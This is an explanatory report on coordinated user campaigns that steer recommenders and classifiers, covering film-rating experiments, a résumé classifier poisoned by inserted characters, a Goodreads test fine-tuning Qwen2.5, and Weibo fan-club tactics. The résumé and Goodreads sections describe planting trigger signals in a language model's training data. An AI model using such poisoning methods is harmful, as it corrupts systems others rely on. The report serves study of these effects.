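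Some targets may have been films that only one or two members had rated, each giving five stars. The promoters could then add many new ratings, which would shrink their disadvantage but probably not remove it, because the average rating in MovieLens 100k is about 3.5, which is 1.5 stars below the maximum and 2.5 above the minimum.

The experiment therefore cannot show that demotion is easier in itself. The hit ratio fell by at most about 40% and rose by at most about 20%, a smaller difference than the one between the room to lower and to raise ratings in the example. The promoters may even have had more effect per star changed. *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023), a study of fake users, deals with the same problem by dividing the change in a film's predicted rating by the largest change possible. A film that rises from 4.5 to 4.7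 has covered 40% of the distance to five stars, and one that falls from 4.5 to 3.1 has covered 40% of the distance to one star, although the drop is seven times as large as the rise. On a larger MovieLens data set, the study reports that the predicted rating of a target within one cluster fell by about 85% of the possible distance in the most favourable case it describes, and by less in others.

Demoters may still have the easier job in practice, because opponents usually target something prominent, while fans often want to help something few people know. But the film experiment doesn't include fans who set out to promote little-known films. Its promoters push the films they already rate highest, and many of these may be well known.

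### Two groups at once

Karan and colleagues then let both groups act, each on its own ten films. The table gives the sign of the constructiveness score in the main version, where the starting clusters are as far apart as possible. The last column gives the sign expected if the groups affected each other only by competing for places in the top ten.

| The group | The other group | Sign of the score | Effect on the group | Sign expected from competition for places |
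|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoter | Promoter | Positive | Helps | Negative |
| Demoter | Demoter | Negative | Helps | Positive |
| Promoter | Demoter | Negative | Hinders | Positive |
| Demoter | Promoter | Positive | Hinders | Negative |

Groups that push in the same direction help each other, and groups that push in opposite directions hurt each other, even though their members have very different tastes. Competition for places on a list would produce the opposite in every case. Because a list has only ten places, two promoters with different films would get in each other's way, and a demoter who cleared ten films off people's lists would make room for a promoter's films.

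The simplest explanation would be that the groups' targets overlap. Karan and colleagues describe the groups' films as different sets, but a rule that gives each group its own favourites allows a film to be in both sets. People with quite different tastes may all love a few famous films. If two groups of 50 share four targets, two promoting groups act as one group of 100 on those four films, while a promoting group and a demoting group work directly against each other.

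Overlap between the groups' films is probably not the only cause. It should be greatest at p = 0.1, when both groups are cross-sections of the same audience, yet Karan and colleagues found that the best results generally did not come at either extreme of p. The model also connects films that the groups do not share. A new rating changes the model's numbers for the film and for the person who rated it, which in turn changes its numbers for other films that person has rated. One could separate the two causes by rerunning the test with groups whose films do not overlap.

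In the main version, the scores lie on a scale from about −0.3 to 0.1. In the two versions that pick the starting clusters at random, the scale has no labelled value above zero. Two promoters therefore help each other only slightly, and a promoter undoes little of a demoter's work. The larger scores are all negative, so they come from demoters, who either reinforce each other or undo promoters' gains.

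The limits of the rating scale would produce the same imbalance. For a film with a predicted rating of 4.2, five stars is 0.8 above the prediction and one star is 3.2 below. On a film that both groups have picked, one demoter would offset about four promoters. Karan and colleagues do not give the group size behind these scores, so readers cannot calculate the effect per member.

### The 75% loss came from a résumé classifier

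The paper's abstract reports that a second group can cut the first one's success by as much as 75%, but this figure comes from an experiment with a résumé classifier, not from the films. Karan and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on 20,000 résumés to assign each to one of ten jobs, and tested it on 5,000 others. Two groups each inserted a special character after every 20 words of their résumés and labelled them with a chosen job, software developer for one group and web developer for the other. When the characters were { and }, which are rare in the data, the groups did little harm to each other and sometimes helped. The 75% loss occurred when they used two unusual punctuation marks that appear nowhere in the data. The probable cause is the tokeniser, the component that splits text into the units a model reads. It treats the two marks as identical, so the model received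 one signal with two contradictory labels, and one group usually had nearly all the success. With 1% of the résumés each, the software developer group succeeded about 90% of the time and the web developer group about 10%. When the web developer group had 2%, it succeeded nearly always and the other group almost never.

A simple linear classifier showed far less interference, so the effect depends heavily on the model. The film recommender has no tokeniser that could confuse two films, so the résumé result is relevant mainly as a warning that two groups can interfere with each other even when their targets and methods differ, and may have no way of finding out beforehand.

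### A formula for rivals and allies

The formula by Hardt and colleagues has only one group in it. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, added a second group. For a model that learns its training data perfectly, their guarantee for the first group is

S(α₁) ≥ 1 − (α₂ / α₁) · o · d − ((1 − α₁ − α₂) / α₁) · ξ · Δ

The last term is the competition from ordinary data, as before. The new middle term is the competition from the second group, whose share is α₂. Here o is the fraction of the second group's data that carries the first group's signal, and d, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly those data favour a different label.

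If two groups each supply 0.5% of the data and one ordinary résumé in 10,000 carries the signal, the last term lowers the first group's guarantee by at most about two percentage points. The guarantee is 98% if none of the second group's data carry the signal, and 73% if a quarter of them carry it, all with a rival label. If all of them carry it with a rival label, there is no guarantee. The tokeniser caused this last case by making the two groups' different marks count as the same signal. A rival a tenth as large whose data all carry the signal would lower the guarantee by only ten points, so a big group can ignore a small one.

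*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar guarantee for any number of groups. The penalty excludes groups that want the same label, however much their signals overlap, so allies neither weaken nor strengthen a group's guarantee.

The same team corrected this in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*. Suppose four groups each have 1% of the data. If they all attach the same label to the same signal, they count as one group with 4%, apart from some extra statistical uncertainty. If their signals don't overlap, each group counts only as 1%. If they attach different labels to the same signal, the guarantee fails for all four. In a simulation, four groups together held 40% of the data. When the groups were similar in size, the average guarantee was 0.97 with one shared label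 and close to zero with different labels.

The team also trained ordinary classifiers on data that two groups had changed. Decision-tree models reached the guaranteed success in all 60 test settings, and logistic regression, a simpler method, did so in 58. But in 17 of the 60 settings, the guarantee was so low that any result would have met it.

In the classifier, adding an association is easier than erasing one, which seems to contradict the film experiment. A group that adds an association can choose a rare signal, but a group that wants to erase one has to outweigh all the data that support it. By this reasoning, demoters should have the harder task.

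To erase a label, a group has to make another label the most frequent one, whereas to demote a film it only has to lower the predicted rating until ten other films score higher. This can happen even if the film keeps nearly all its admirers. Promoters of a film also can't choose a rare signal, because the film is fixed and they can't choose the context of a star rating as they can with a place in a playlist.

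If the theory holds roughly for playlists, two fan clubs that both use InClust would conflict, because they would insert different songs before the same hits. A recommendation list with several dozen places may still have room for both songs. Clubs that use DirLoF would conflict less often, since each places its song after rare songs from its own members' playlists.

A group needs to know something about the other groups to tell whether it is in the conflicting case. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* proposes that the platform or a trusted intermediary could publish one combined figure for how strongly all other groups oppose a given signal, without revealing who they are. Without this figure, the safe assumption for a group is that all the others oppose it, which makes small groups look hopeless even when they have allies. A platform that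 regards these groups as a nuisance has little reason to publish the figure.

### Members who get the instructions wrong

The second group in the formula can also be members of the first group who misunderstood what to do. A member who inserts the wrong character or picks the wrong label supplies data that may work against the rest, and the mathematics is the same as for an opponent.

Karan and colleagues tested this with the résumé classifier, running every setting 15 times. They let up to half the members make several types of mistakes. Some members used a wrong character but kept the 20-word spacing, and others used the right character in random places. Wrong characters did more damage than wrong places, and the damage grew when members picked them from a larger set. For groups with about 1% of the data, mistakes in the text alone made little difference.

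Wrong labels were much worse. In a group with 0.5% of the data, success fell from nearly 100% to below 60% when the careless members got both the character and the label wrong. A group with 0.25% of the data in which 10% of members made mistakes did better than a group with 0.5% in which 40% did. The larger group still had more members who followed the instructions correctly (0.3% of the data against 0.225%), so its careless members must have done active harm. This is a version of Ostrom's advantage for small groups, since an organiser who doubles the membership can end up with less success if a larger share of members make mistakes.

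A fan who puts a song in the wrong place in a playlist mostly wastes one insertion, but mistakes by fans rating films can do more damage. Fans may disagree about which films the campaign covers, as in Karan and colleagues' example of a group that wants to promote romantic comedies but whose members have different ideas of which films qualify. Fans may also misread the rating scale. For the film with a predicted rating of 4.2, a promoter who thinks one star is the best rating cancels the effect of about four others. In the simulated film groups, all fifty members rated all ten films as instructed, so the measured effects are closer to an upper limit than to a prediction of what a real group of the same size and make-up would achieve.

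## Mainstream readers boosting niche books: a model and a test on Goodreads data

The music fans and film promoters in the earlier tests pushed things they liked themselves. Other users boost content mainly for other people's sake, because they think a platform's algorithm is holding it back. On BookTok, the part of TikTok devoted to books, readers who noticed that the app rarely promoted authors from marginalised groups deliberately engaged with posts about those authors' books. In *User Altruism in Recommendation Systems*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025) modeled such campaigns mathematically and tested the idea on data from Goodreads, a site where readers list and rate books and some have organised waves of low ratings.

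### Boosting what an algorithm seems to suppress

*Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity* (Karizat, Delmonaco and colleagues, 2021) studied TikTok users' theories about how the app's algorithm treats people like them. Participants who believed that it suppressed marginalised identities resisted both individually, by changing how they presented themselves, and through collective action. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) surveyed 627 TikTok users in the UK and found that marginalised users often felt that the platform censored their content when it had broken no rules.

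Such feelings don't establish that suppression occurs, or what causes it. The cause matters because boosting can only correct a bias that the software has learned from users' behaviour. It does little if moderators hold videos back on purpose. In 2020, The Intercept reported that TikTok had told its moderators to do this to posts by people who looked poor or ugly. The model covers only unintended suppression.

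To find out how common such behaviour is, Fedorova and colleagues surveyed 100 adults in the United States in May 2025. Of these, 92 thought their own activity affected what platforms recommended to them, and 57 thought it affected what other people saw. Twenty had engaged with an item to make it appear in other people's feeds, and twenty had avoided an item to keep it out of them. Eight had done both, so 32 in total had tried to influence other people's feeds.

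Most of the boosters (16 of 20) wanted to promote sources they liked or morally supported, and six mentioned charity. One had liked, saved and shared a woman's appeal for money on TikTok so that more people would see it. The avoiders' reasons varied more. Eight wanted to stop harmful content from spreading and seven mentioned politics, but one of the political answers was about the respondent's own safety, and two people wanted to hide their interests from others. The 32 therefore probably include some who misread the question. Respondents also reported only whether they had ever done this, not whether they had done it with others, so the survey shows that many individuals have the motive but gives little information about the size of collectives.

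### What the platform keeps and what it drops

The model begins with a table of true preferences, R*, which holds how much each reader would enjoy each book. The platform has access only to the revealed preferences, R̃, which are the ratings, likes and viewing times that readers supply. From these it computes a simplified table, R̂, and shows each reader the book with the highest value in her row. If several books tie, it shows the most popular.

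To simplify the table, the platform treats it as a sum of patterns. Each pattern combines a taste, meaning a set of books that go together, with a record of how far each reader shares it. The pattern's strength is called its singular value. If n readers each give the same book a rating of 1 and rate nothing else, and nobody else rates that book, they form a pattern of strength √n. The platform keeps the patterns stronger than a threshold τ (tau) and drops the rest. Matrix factorisation has much the same effect, because its short lists of numbers can hold only a few patterns.

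A platform has seen only a small part of the ratings, so it looks for the simplest complete table that agrees with them. Fedorova and colleagues give the example of ten readers and ten books, where two of the readers each love one book that nobody else rates. If the platform is missing those two ratings out of 100, the simplest table can contain zeros in their place, and those two readers get poor recommendations. Other tables may be just as simple and give those readers better recommendations, so the model describes only the possible outcome with the most zeros.

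When everybody reports honestly and the threshold lies between the strengths of the mainstream and niche patterns, all mainstream readers get their favourite book. Niche readers get a popular book they do not want, because their rows in the simplified table are all zeros and the system breaks the tie in favour of the most popular title.

### Two helpers or eight

Suppose eight readers rate a bestseller 1, two others rate a niche book 1, and the platform drops patterns with a singular value of 1.6 or less. The bestseller's pattern has a singular value of √8, or 2.83, and the niche book's has √2, or 1.41. The platform therefore drops the niche pattern and shows all ten readers the bestseller.

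Now some of the bestseller's readers also rate the niche book. They all give it the same rating, η (eta), although their true interest in it is zero. The table shows the results for η = 0.9.

| Mainstream readers who help | Strength of the weaker pattern | What the platform shows | Readers who get the book they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | The bestseller to everyone | 8 of 10 |
| 1 | 1.63 | Each reader's favourite | 10 |
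| 2 | 1.72 | Each reader's favourite | 10 |
| 4 | 1.66 | Each reader's favourite | 10 |
| 5 | 1.56 | The bestseller to everyone | 8 |
| 7 | 1.24 | The bestseller to everyone | 8 |
| 8 | 1.02 | The niche book to everyone | 2 |

With two helpers, the platform keeps both patterns and everyone is recommended the book they prefer, including the helpers, who still rate the bestseller higher than the niche book. With five, the campaign fails and the recommendations are the same as before. With all eight, the platform keeps a single pattern in which the niche book comes first, because its ratings now add up to 9.2 and the bestseller's to 8. The eight helpers are then no longer recommended the book they prefer, and only the two niche readers are.

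More helpers can do worse than fewer. Each helper adds to the niche book's ratings, which strengthens its pattern, but also makes its audience look more like the bestseller's. After the third helper, the second effect is larger. Once all eight take part, nearly everyone who rates one book rates the other, so the platform has little reason to treat the two books as separate tastes.

With two helpers, any η between about 0.67 and 1 works. A lower rating leaves the niche pattern below the threshold, and a higher one would make the platform show the helpers the niche book instead of their favourite.

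### When success is guaranteed

Fedorova and colleagues prove that a campaign succeeds under two conditions. They assume that mainstream and niche readers have no books in common, that the target's own readers like nothing else, and that the platform would drop the niche patterns if nobody helped. The first condition is that η must be smaller than the rating any mainstream reader gives to her favourite, so that the helpers keep their own recommendations. The second is

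τ < √( min(σ², η²·m + A) − η·√n·M )

m is the number of helpers, and A is the sum of the squared ratings that the niche book gets from its own readers, so η²·m + A measures the book's total support. σ is the strength of the weakest mainstream pattern, and the benefit of adding support is capped at σ². The last term is the penalty for resemblance, where n is the number of mainstream books and M is the largest total rating that the helpers give to any one of them. This penalty keeps growing as helpers join, even after the benefit reaches its cap.

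The formula can fail to guarantee success for a campaign that works. For the two helpers above, it gives √(3.62 − 1.8), or 1.35, which is below the threshold of 1.6, even though their campaign succeeds. It can't guarantee success for any group in that example, because all the helpers love the same bestseller.

Suppose there are four bestsellers with eight readers each, and one reader of each helps. M is then 1, the formula gives 1.85, and success is certain. The actual strength of the niche pattern is 2.09. Four helpers who all love the same bestseller would raise it only to 1.66. A group with varied tastes therefore does better than a uniform group of the same size, because its members do not tie the niche book to any one bestseller. Mixed groups also did better among the demoters in Karan and colleagues' film experiment.

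The paper also gives an algorithm that computes the range of η allowed by the two conditions and returns the midpoint. For the four varied helpers, the range is 0.7 to 1, so it returns 0.85. For the two helpers in the first example, it returns zero, which means it found no value with a guarantee. In an appendix, Fedorova and colleagues prove similar results for readers whose tastes overlap and helpers who each choose their own rating, but they have no algorithm for that case.

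### Two tests on Goodreads data

The first version of the paper, from June 2025, includes a simulation that follows the model closely. It treats genres as the items and the number of books a user has reviewed in a genre as the rating. In the simulation, either a third or half of the readers of romance, the most popular genre, review extra books in a less popular one. Total satisfaction, as defined in the model, rose by 8 to 10%, and satisfaction for some of the small groups of niche readers rose as much as fifteenfold.

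When half of the romance readers took part, however, the readers of the boosted genre gained little and the readers of other small genres gained more. When a third took part, all of these groups gained. With a third of romance readers boosting children's books, the result also held only if the platform set its threshold between 4,948 and 4,976, a window of about half a per cent. Fedorova and colleagues conceded that it may be unrealistic to expect a platform to cut off its patterns there.

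In the February 2026 revision they report a different test, which does not meet the model's assumptions. They fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen2.5, a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters, to recommend young-adult books. For each user, the language model gets a list of up to 25 books that the user shelved, read or rated before 2015, along with four books from 2015. It must name the two that the user added to their shelf; the other two are random. The training data cover 85,238 users and the test data another 21,310.

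Without a campaign, the model picked both correct books from four options for 66.9% of test users, compared with one in six by chance. But it strongly favoured popular books. To measure this, Fedorova and colleagues chose ten little-known target books and took the 149 test users who had shelved one of them. They replaced the two random options with books by the 100 most popular authors. The model picked the target for 47 of the 149 users (32%), which is worse than the 50% expected from choosing two of the four titles at random.

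The collective consisted of 80% of the training users who had shelved one of the 30 most popular books and none of the targets. For each member, the experiment replaced the less popular of the two shelved 2015 books with a randomly chosen target. It also added one, three or seven older books by the target authors to the member's history, each marked as read and rated four stars. The table adds up the results for all ten targets.

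| Training data | Interested readers offered the target (of 149) | Both books right | One right | None right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 47 | 66.9% | 31.9% | 1.2% |
| 1 extra interaction | 145 | 64.8% | 33.8% | 1.4% |
| 3 extra interactions | 145 | 65.1% | 33.6% | 1.3% |
| 7 extra interactions | 142 | 64.0% | 34.6% | 1.4% |

The campaign worked almost completely, and the popularity of the competing books made little difference. Against books by the 30 most popular authors, one extra interaction raised the number of readers offered the target from 31 to 143. Against books by the top 1,000, it rose from 53 to 144. The paper's percentage gains for single authors look larger because the starting numbers are so small. The largest, 1,399% for Matthew Crow, is a rise from one reader in 15 to all 15. Interactions beyond the first added nothing, which suggests that most of the effect came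 from the replaced shelf entries.

Fedorova and colleagues report that accuracy fell by no more than 0.2%, but they count an answer as correct even if only one of the two books is right. The share of users for whom both were right fell by 1.8 to 2.9 percentage points, or roughly 400 to 600 of the 21,310 test users. The researchers trained each model only once, so part of the fall may be due to chance.

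A more serious gap is that the test never offers a target book to readers who would not want it. In the altered training data, a target was the right answer for many readers with mainstream tastes but rarely a wrong option, because the wrong options were drawn at random from all the books of 2015. The model could have learned to pick a target whenever it sees one. The figures would then be nearly the same, because targets are also rarely among the wrong options in the general accuracy test. This would be the same failure as in the example with eight helpers, where everyone gets the niche book. Offering the ten targets to users who had not shelved them would show whether this happened.

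### Why the platform can profit

Users boost suppressed content as a protest against the platform, but in the model the platform benefits. Fedorova and colleagues consider two possible goals for the platform. If its goal is accurate recommendations, it gains as much as the readers do, because a successful campaign gives some niche readers the right book and leaves no one else worse off. In the example with two helpers, the total true rating of the recommended books rises from 8 to 10.

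A platform that wants engagement, which it can sell to advertisers, always gains from the campaign, whether or not the campaign helps anybody, because the model measures engagement as the sum of all reported ratings and each helper adds η to it. Two helpers raise the sum from 10 to 11.8. All eight raise it to 17.2, the highest value in the example, although eight of the ten readers then get a book they don't want.

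They conclude that a good recommender need not remove the incentive for such campaigns. Their argument is stronger for accuracy than for engagement, but in both cases it ignores the burden of added complexity. The platform in the model drops weak patterns because a simpler table is easier to learn and store, and the campaign forces it to keep one more. The profit calculation deducts nothing for this. If the extra pattern is worth having, the platform could also lower its threshold without a campaign. The June 2025 version lists a platform that is penalized for additional complexity as a subject for future work.

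Data Skeptic's *Collective Altruism in Recommender Systems*, a podcast interview with Fedorova, describes the gain as clearer signals about what users want. This description fits the niche readers, whose tastes the platform would otherwise lose. The helpers' ratings are a less clear signal because they indicate an interest the helpers do not have.

### Could such a collective exist?

A collective of 80% of mainstream readers is far larger than the survey supports. Only 20 of 100 people had ever boosted an item for others, and they had not all chosen the same ten items. In the playlist experiment by Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, about 250 playlists out of nearly a million were enough to amplify a song. Fedorova and colleagues acknowledge the problem but say that retraining many models would have taken too many resources. Because the improvement was so large, they write, "we expect smaller percentages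 to still work."

The expectation is reasonable because the effect is already close to its maximum at 80%, and the model also supports it. In the model, a campaign needs enough added support to lift the niche pattern over the threshold, and the size of the mainstream audience hardly matters. If the bestseller in the example had 8,000 readers instead of eight and the threshold stayed at 1.6, a single helper would still be enough. But a platform with that many ratings would probably drop much stronger patterns too, so the campaign would need correspondingly more helpers. Only a test with smaller collectives could show how far the share can fall.

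In the abstract of a workshop version, *Altruistic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (NeurIPS workshop on algorithmic collective action, December 2025), Fedorova and colleagues argue that even "minimally altruistic" users have a reason to take part, because no other user loses anything. This holds if rating a book takes no effort and the platform shows each reader one book. If it shows a list of k books, η must be smaller than each mainstream reader's k-th highest rating, or the niche book takes a place in the helpers' own lists. Longer lists therefore permit only a weaker boost, so the campaign needs more helpers.

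The members of the simulated Goodreads collective give up more than that. Each member shelves a book they did not choose and leaves out a less popular one they did choose. Ten obscure authors gain thousands of apparent readers, while other authors, some of whom may be nearly as obscure, lose them.

Coordinating helpers may be harder than finding willing ones. To compute η, organisers need to know the platform's threshold, the strength of the mainstream patterns and the tastes of their own members. Fedorova and colleagues prove that small errors in these estimates do no harm, but platforms do not publish their thresholds, so organisers could not tell whether their error was small. They also cannot easily stop extra people from answering a public appeal to like a video, and in the example a fifth helper undoes the work of the first four. Platforms also find it difficult to tell coordinated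 people from bots, according to Data Skeptic, so if thousands of people suddenly rate the same few obscure books, the platform may take them for fake accounts.

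## Fan clubs on Weibo: how organisers turn followers into engagement

The simulations mostly assume that members take part and follow instructions. Organisers of real campaigns have to get them to do so, as fans of Chinese and Korean pop stars do every day on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X. In *Let's Influence Algorithms Together*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) followed 12 Chinese fan clubs from 2021 to 2023. They interviewed 43 organisers, whom they call core fans, and 15 ordinary fans, who carry out instructions but have no say in the strategy. Each club had between 100,000 and more than a million followers, and every organiser had run over 30 special campaigns besides the daily routine.

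Two of the researchers joined the clubs' chat groups, spent one to two hours each weekday liking, reposting and commenting like other members, and attended 22 of the organisers' meetings in person. They saw discussions that clubs usually hide from outsiders, but they also influenced the clubs, as organisers sometimes adopted their suggestions. One member of the research team also runs campaigns for her own fan club.

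### Figures for brands and broadcasters

Organisers want to use their idol's numbers to impress the brands that hire celebrities and the broadcasters that book guests. One club leader said brands get figures from data firms, social networks and online shops before they choose an ambassador. A contract brings the idol money and more publicity, because the brand promotes its ambassador and invites them to its events.

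Another organiser divided the figures into three kinds. Sales of albums, magazines and endorsed products show how much fans will spend. Vote-based rankings show how much time they will give. Engagement, meaning likes, comments and reposts, is supposed to show how much attention the idol gets from the public. Fans can raise the first two by buying and voting repeatedly. Engagement is harder to raise because platforms try to filter out artificial activity, so most of the clubs' guesswork is about it.

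Some outside evidence supports the idea that businesses consult such figures. For *East Asian pop music idol production and the emergence of data fandom*, Zhang and Negus (2020) interviewed 16 Chinese fans, all young women. They also describe a list of the "most commercially valuable" Chinese idols of 2018, which the firm Miaozhen Systems compiled from Weibo, WeChat, TikTok, the search engine Baidu and the shopping site Taobao. But neither team interviewed a brand or a broadcaster, so the claim that fans' work wins contracts is based only on what fans said.

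### How a club writes its instructions

Organisers cannot see Weibo's code, so they try to work out its rules from the results. They first collect guides from other clubs, which publish them openly to reach as many of their own fans as possible. Organisers don't trust these guides, since another club's theory may be wrong or suit a different kind of fan. They combine the parts that seem plausible, have their own fans try them, and watch whether the idol's comments and topics rise above those of other fan groups. They then turn what seems to work into a short guide, usually a set of pictures, because fans find pictures clearer than text and easier to pass on than video.

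A fan who worked at Sina, the company behind Weibo, told one organiser how to get a topic onto the trending list. A topic can contain many posts, and the fan advised concentrating likes, comments and reposts on the top one, known as the "source of trend". The organiser wrote a new guide and had her fans use it on a new topic. The topic trended for about two hours, and she told her followers that the guide worked.

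One success is weak evidence that a tip works. Clubs often push a topic when there is news about the idol, which also raises other people's interest, and a promising new guide may bring out more fans than usual. The organiser had no comparable topic that fans pushed in the old way. Switching between the two methods over twenty topics would be a proper test, but if the tip is right, the club would lose some trending topics while using the old method.

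Xiao and colleagues can't settle such questions either, because they have no data from the platforms. They don't know how many of a topic's likes came from club members or where the topic would have ranked without them, so α and S(0) are missing and nobody can calculate an amplification like the one in the Deezer test. They also acknowledge that they studied mainly successful clubs, so they saw few of the failures that would show which rules are wrong.

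Weibo's own actions are better evidence that the clubs have some effect. It has changed how it ranks comments several times after the public complained about fans' tactics. In December 2020, after fan groups had repeatedly manipulated the trending list, it created a separate trending section for entertainment to keep celebrity topics from crowding out public news. Weibo would have had little reason to do this if the campaigns had no effect, though its response doesn't show how large the effect was.

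### Comments, and replies that backfire

Weibo ranks the comments under a post by a score called heat and does not publish the formula. Fans have concluded from observation that heat probably depends on likes, replies, the quality of the accounts involved and other interactions. They like and reply to favourable comments until these fill the top of the section, so a casual reader sees mostly praise. Fans call this controlling the comments. Raising favourable comments also pushes others down. A small group can control the comments, since it only has to outnumber the other people who comment on one post.

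Fans also use a more elaborate tactic they call "buildings within buildings", in which they stack hundreds or thousands of replies under one comment. According to the organiser who received the trending tip, this raises the comment only if the people replying have both a paid VIP membership and "die-hard fan" status with the account that wrote the post. To get this status, a fan must interact with the account on at least five of the past 30 days. Each account requires its own interactions, so a fan who wants to help under posts by the idol, two brands and seven news accounts would have to keep up the status with all ten.

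Most ordinary fans don't qualify, and their replies can make the comment less visible. A second organiser said that Weibo may mistake these replies for bot activity and move the comment to the bottom of the section, which also wastes the effort of fans who did everything right.

Clubs deal with this risk differently depending on their size. Chinese fans of Korean idols form smaller groups that are easier to manage, so their organisers let only qualified members use the tactic. Fans of Chinese celebrities are too numerous to control, so their organisers tell everyone to avoid it and use a weaker tactic that is hard to get wrong. In Karan and colleagues' test with résumés, members' mistakes could likewise make a larger group less successful than a smaller one.

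### Whether to log in to YouTube

To raise the view counts of their idols' YouTube videos, international fan groups tell people to log in before watching, while Chinese groups tell them not to. A Chinese organiser explained that YouTube counts at most three to five plays of a video per user per day, and that Chinese fans often exceed that limit, so they stay logged out to get around it. Fans in Europe and the United States mostly stay within the limit, so they log in to make sure that every play counts.

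By this theory, both groups could be right. Suppose YouTube counts five plays a day from a logged-in user and a fraction q of logged-out plays. A fan who plays a video four times gets four views logged in and 4q logged out, so logging in is never worse. A fan who plays it twenty times gets five views logged in and 20q logged out, so staying logged out is better if q is more than a quarter. But neither group knows q. If YouTube discards most repeated logged-out plays, the Chinese fans' extra plays add almost no views, and the fans might never find out.

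Fans remain partly uncertain even when a platform discloses more about its rules. The Chinese video site Bilibili states that it counts three to five plays per person per day, which makes it easy to write a guide for raising the play count. It explains less clearly how a video gets onto its trending list. Fans passed on a rumour that a video needs 100,000 plays within 24 hours, along with certain numbers of likes and shares, but some videos have made the list with fewer plays and others have missed it with more.

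### Getting people to do the work

The organisers estimate that about 10% of a club's followers take part in daily liking, commenting and sharing. They estimate that 3 to 5% take part in complicated tasks, and up to 20% when there is a new album or an important award nomination. In a club with 500,000 followers, that would be 50,000 people on an ordinary day and up to 100,000 for a major event. Even 20% is far below the 80% in Fedorova and colleagues' Goodreads test.

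Xiao and colleagues stress that these are the organisers' subjective estimates. If 10% of followers take part, the 12 clubs would need more than 830,000 followers each on average to bring out one million people a day, which is still short of the "millions of fans" in the paper's title. Of the 43 organisers, 25 managed clubs with fewer than 500,000 followers. The guides are public, so fans who don't follow a club may use them too, but nobody has counted these fans.

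The economist Mancur Olson explained why large groups often fail to act even when all their members want the same thing. If a brand hires the idol, even fans who did nothing to help can enjoy the success. One fan's likes take time but hardly change the outcome, so fans are tempted to leave the work to others. Olson argued that this free-rider problem gets worse as groups grow, because each person has less reason to contribute and the group is harder to organise. An ordinary fan who found the work exhausting said, "if I don't do it, there will be other fans who will."

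Clubs respond partly by making the work easier. One organiser noticed that fans who play a video on Bilibili's phone app have to tap the screen every 20 minutes, but the web version repeats the video by itself. She therefore asks fans to play videos in the morning, when many are at a computer at work. Others use programs that tap the screen automatically. All the organisers agreed that more people take part when a task needs less manual effort, though they have no figures to prove it.

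Organisers also try to convince fans that the work matters by pointing to other idols who won contracts after their numbers improved. When arguments are not enough, they use what fans call guilt-tripping. One organiser described it as a story in three parts. The organiser first recalls how hard the idol has worked and asks whether fans want it all to go to waste, then presents the idol as alone now, without the company backing or connections that rivals have. The story ends with an account, as alarming as possible, of what will happen if fans do nothing. Many fans object that this exploits their feelings, and some ignore it.

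Concert tickets address Olson's free-rider problem more directly. Clubs cannot stop free riders from enjoying the idol's success, but they can consider how much data work each fan has done when they hand out gifts or priority access to tickets. Fans who refuse to do the work also have trouble being accepted in the community. The organiser who described this system had said earlier that fans do the work "purely out of love", without financial or other incentives, which is hard to reconcile with the tickets.

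Some rewards come from the idol's own company. Zhang and Negus report that a club's data teams obtain merchandise and tickets to exclusive events from the company and give them to fans who complete their tasks. In these cases the company is rewarding people for publicity, so the campaign is close to ordinary marketing.

Some clubs also ask each fan to be counted more than once. Xiao and colleagues reproduce a guide in which fans of the actor Xiao Zhan explain how to make several "reservations" for his new drama on Weibo. A reservation is a request for a notification when the drama starts, and Weibo generally allows one per user, so the total is supposed to show how many people are looking forward to it. Fans who register extra accounts to make more reservations do admire the actor, but they use the same method as a shilling attack.

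### Critics and rival fans

Clubs divide the work of defending an idol among specialised teams. A fan who helped run data work for a famous Chinese idol described four of them to Zhang and Negus. One team watches Weibo's charts for changes as they happen. Another runs the club's account and answers private messages. A third responds to any change by calling for reposts and positive comments and trying to get rid of negative ones. The fourth compiles the day's figures. Other fans do "anti-criticism" work, and data teams may suggest what to write against "enemy fans" and how to get hostile remarks taken down.

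Fans of different idols also compete for places in the same rankings. In the film experiment, two promoting groups could help each other slightly, but on a chart one club can rise only if another falls, so each has a reason to match its rivals' efforts. In July 2019, after someone remarked that the 40-year-old singer Jay Chou had few fans, his middle-aged admirers learned how to push him up the rankings and beat 21-year-old Cai Xukun's fans, who regularly did the same for him.

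Hostile posts can also be a way to make money. In June 2026, police in the southern city of Heyuan arrested 12 people, according to 猛犸新闻's *起底敲诈迪丽热巴饭圈黑产链* (2026). The group had hired writers to collect gossip about stars and used an AI agent to post through several large accounts. It spread negative stories while dramas and variety shows were on the air, then pressed producers to buy "drama protection". Studios would have reason to pay only if they believed that a burst of hostile posts could hurt a show.

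### What the regulator ordered in 2021

Chinese authorities stepped in after a scandal over the talent show *Youth With You 3* in May 2021. Fans of contestants bought a sponsor's milk drinks by the case because codes in the bottle caps gave them votes, and a video appeared to show people pouring the milk away. The video caused an outcry, though Varsity, a Hong Kong student magazine, noted that it could not be confirmed. Beijing's broadcasting authority ordered the producers to suspend recording and banned paid voting in online shows.

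On 25 August, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued ten measures, translated in DigiChina's *Notice Concerning Further Strengthening Control Over the “Fan Circle” Mess* (2021). The table lists those most directly related to the clubs' methods.

| What the regulator ordered | Club practice affected |
|---|---|
| Platforms must remove all rankings of individual stars and groups. They may still rank songs, films and other works, without showing artists' names. | Voting an idol up a chart |
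| Rankings of works must give less weight to check-ins, likes and comments, and more to expert opinion and a work's "orientation". | Repeated liking and commenting |
| Fan club accounts need authorisation from the star's agency, which must supervise them. | Clubs run by independent organisers |
| Platforms must dissolve groups devoted to voting, fundraising or controlling comments, and close boards where fans share chart tips or give each other data tasks. | Guides and division of labour |
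| Shops may not show or rank how much each fan has bought. | Status earned by spending |
| Minors may not run fan groups, and platforms must restrict their voting. | Recruiting young fans |

The second measure changes the ranking formula. Counting expert opinion makes a ranking harder for fans to influence, but the ranking then reflects public taste less. "Orientation" refers to the values a work promotes, so officials gain influence over the ranking as fans lose it. The regulator told local authorities to treat the matter as one of "online political security and ideological security", and more accurate rankings were at most a side effect.

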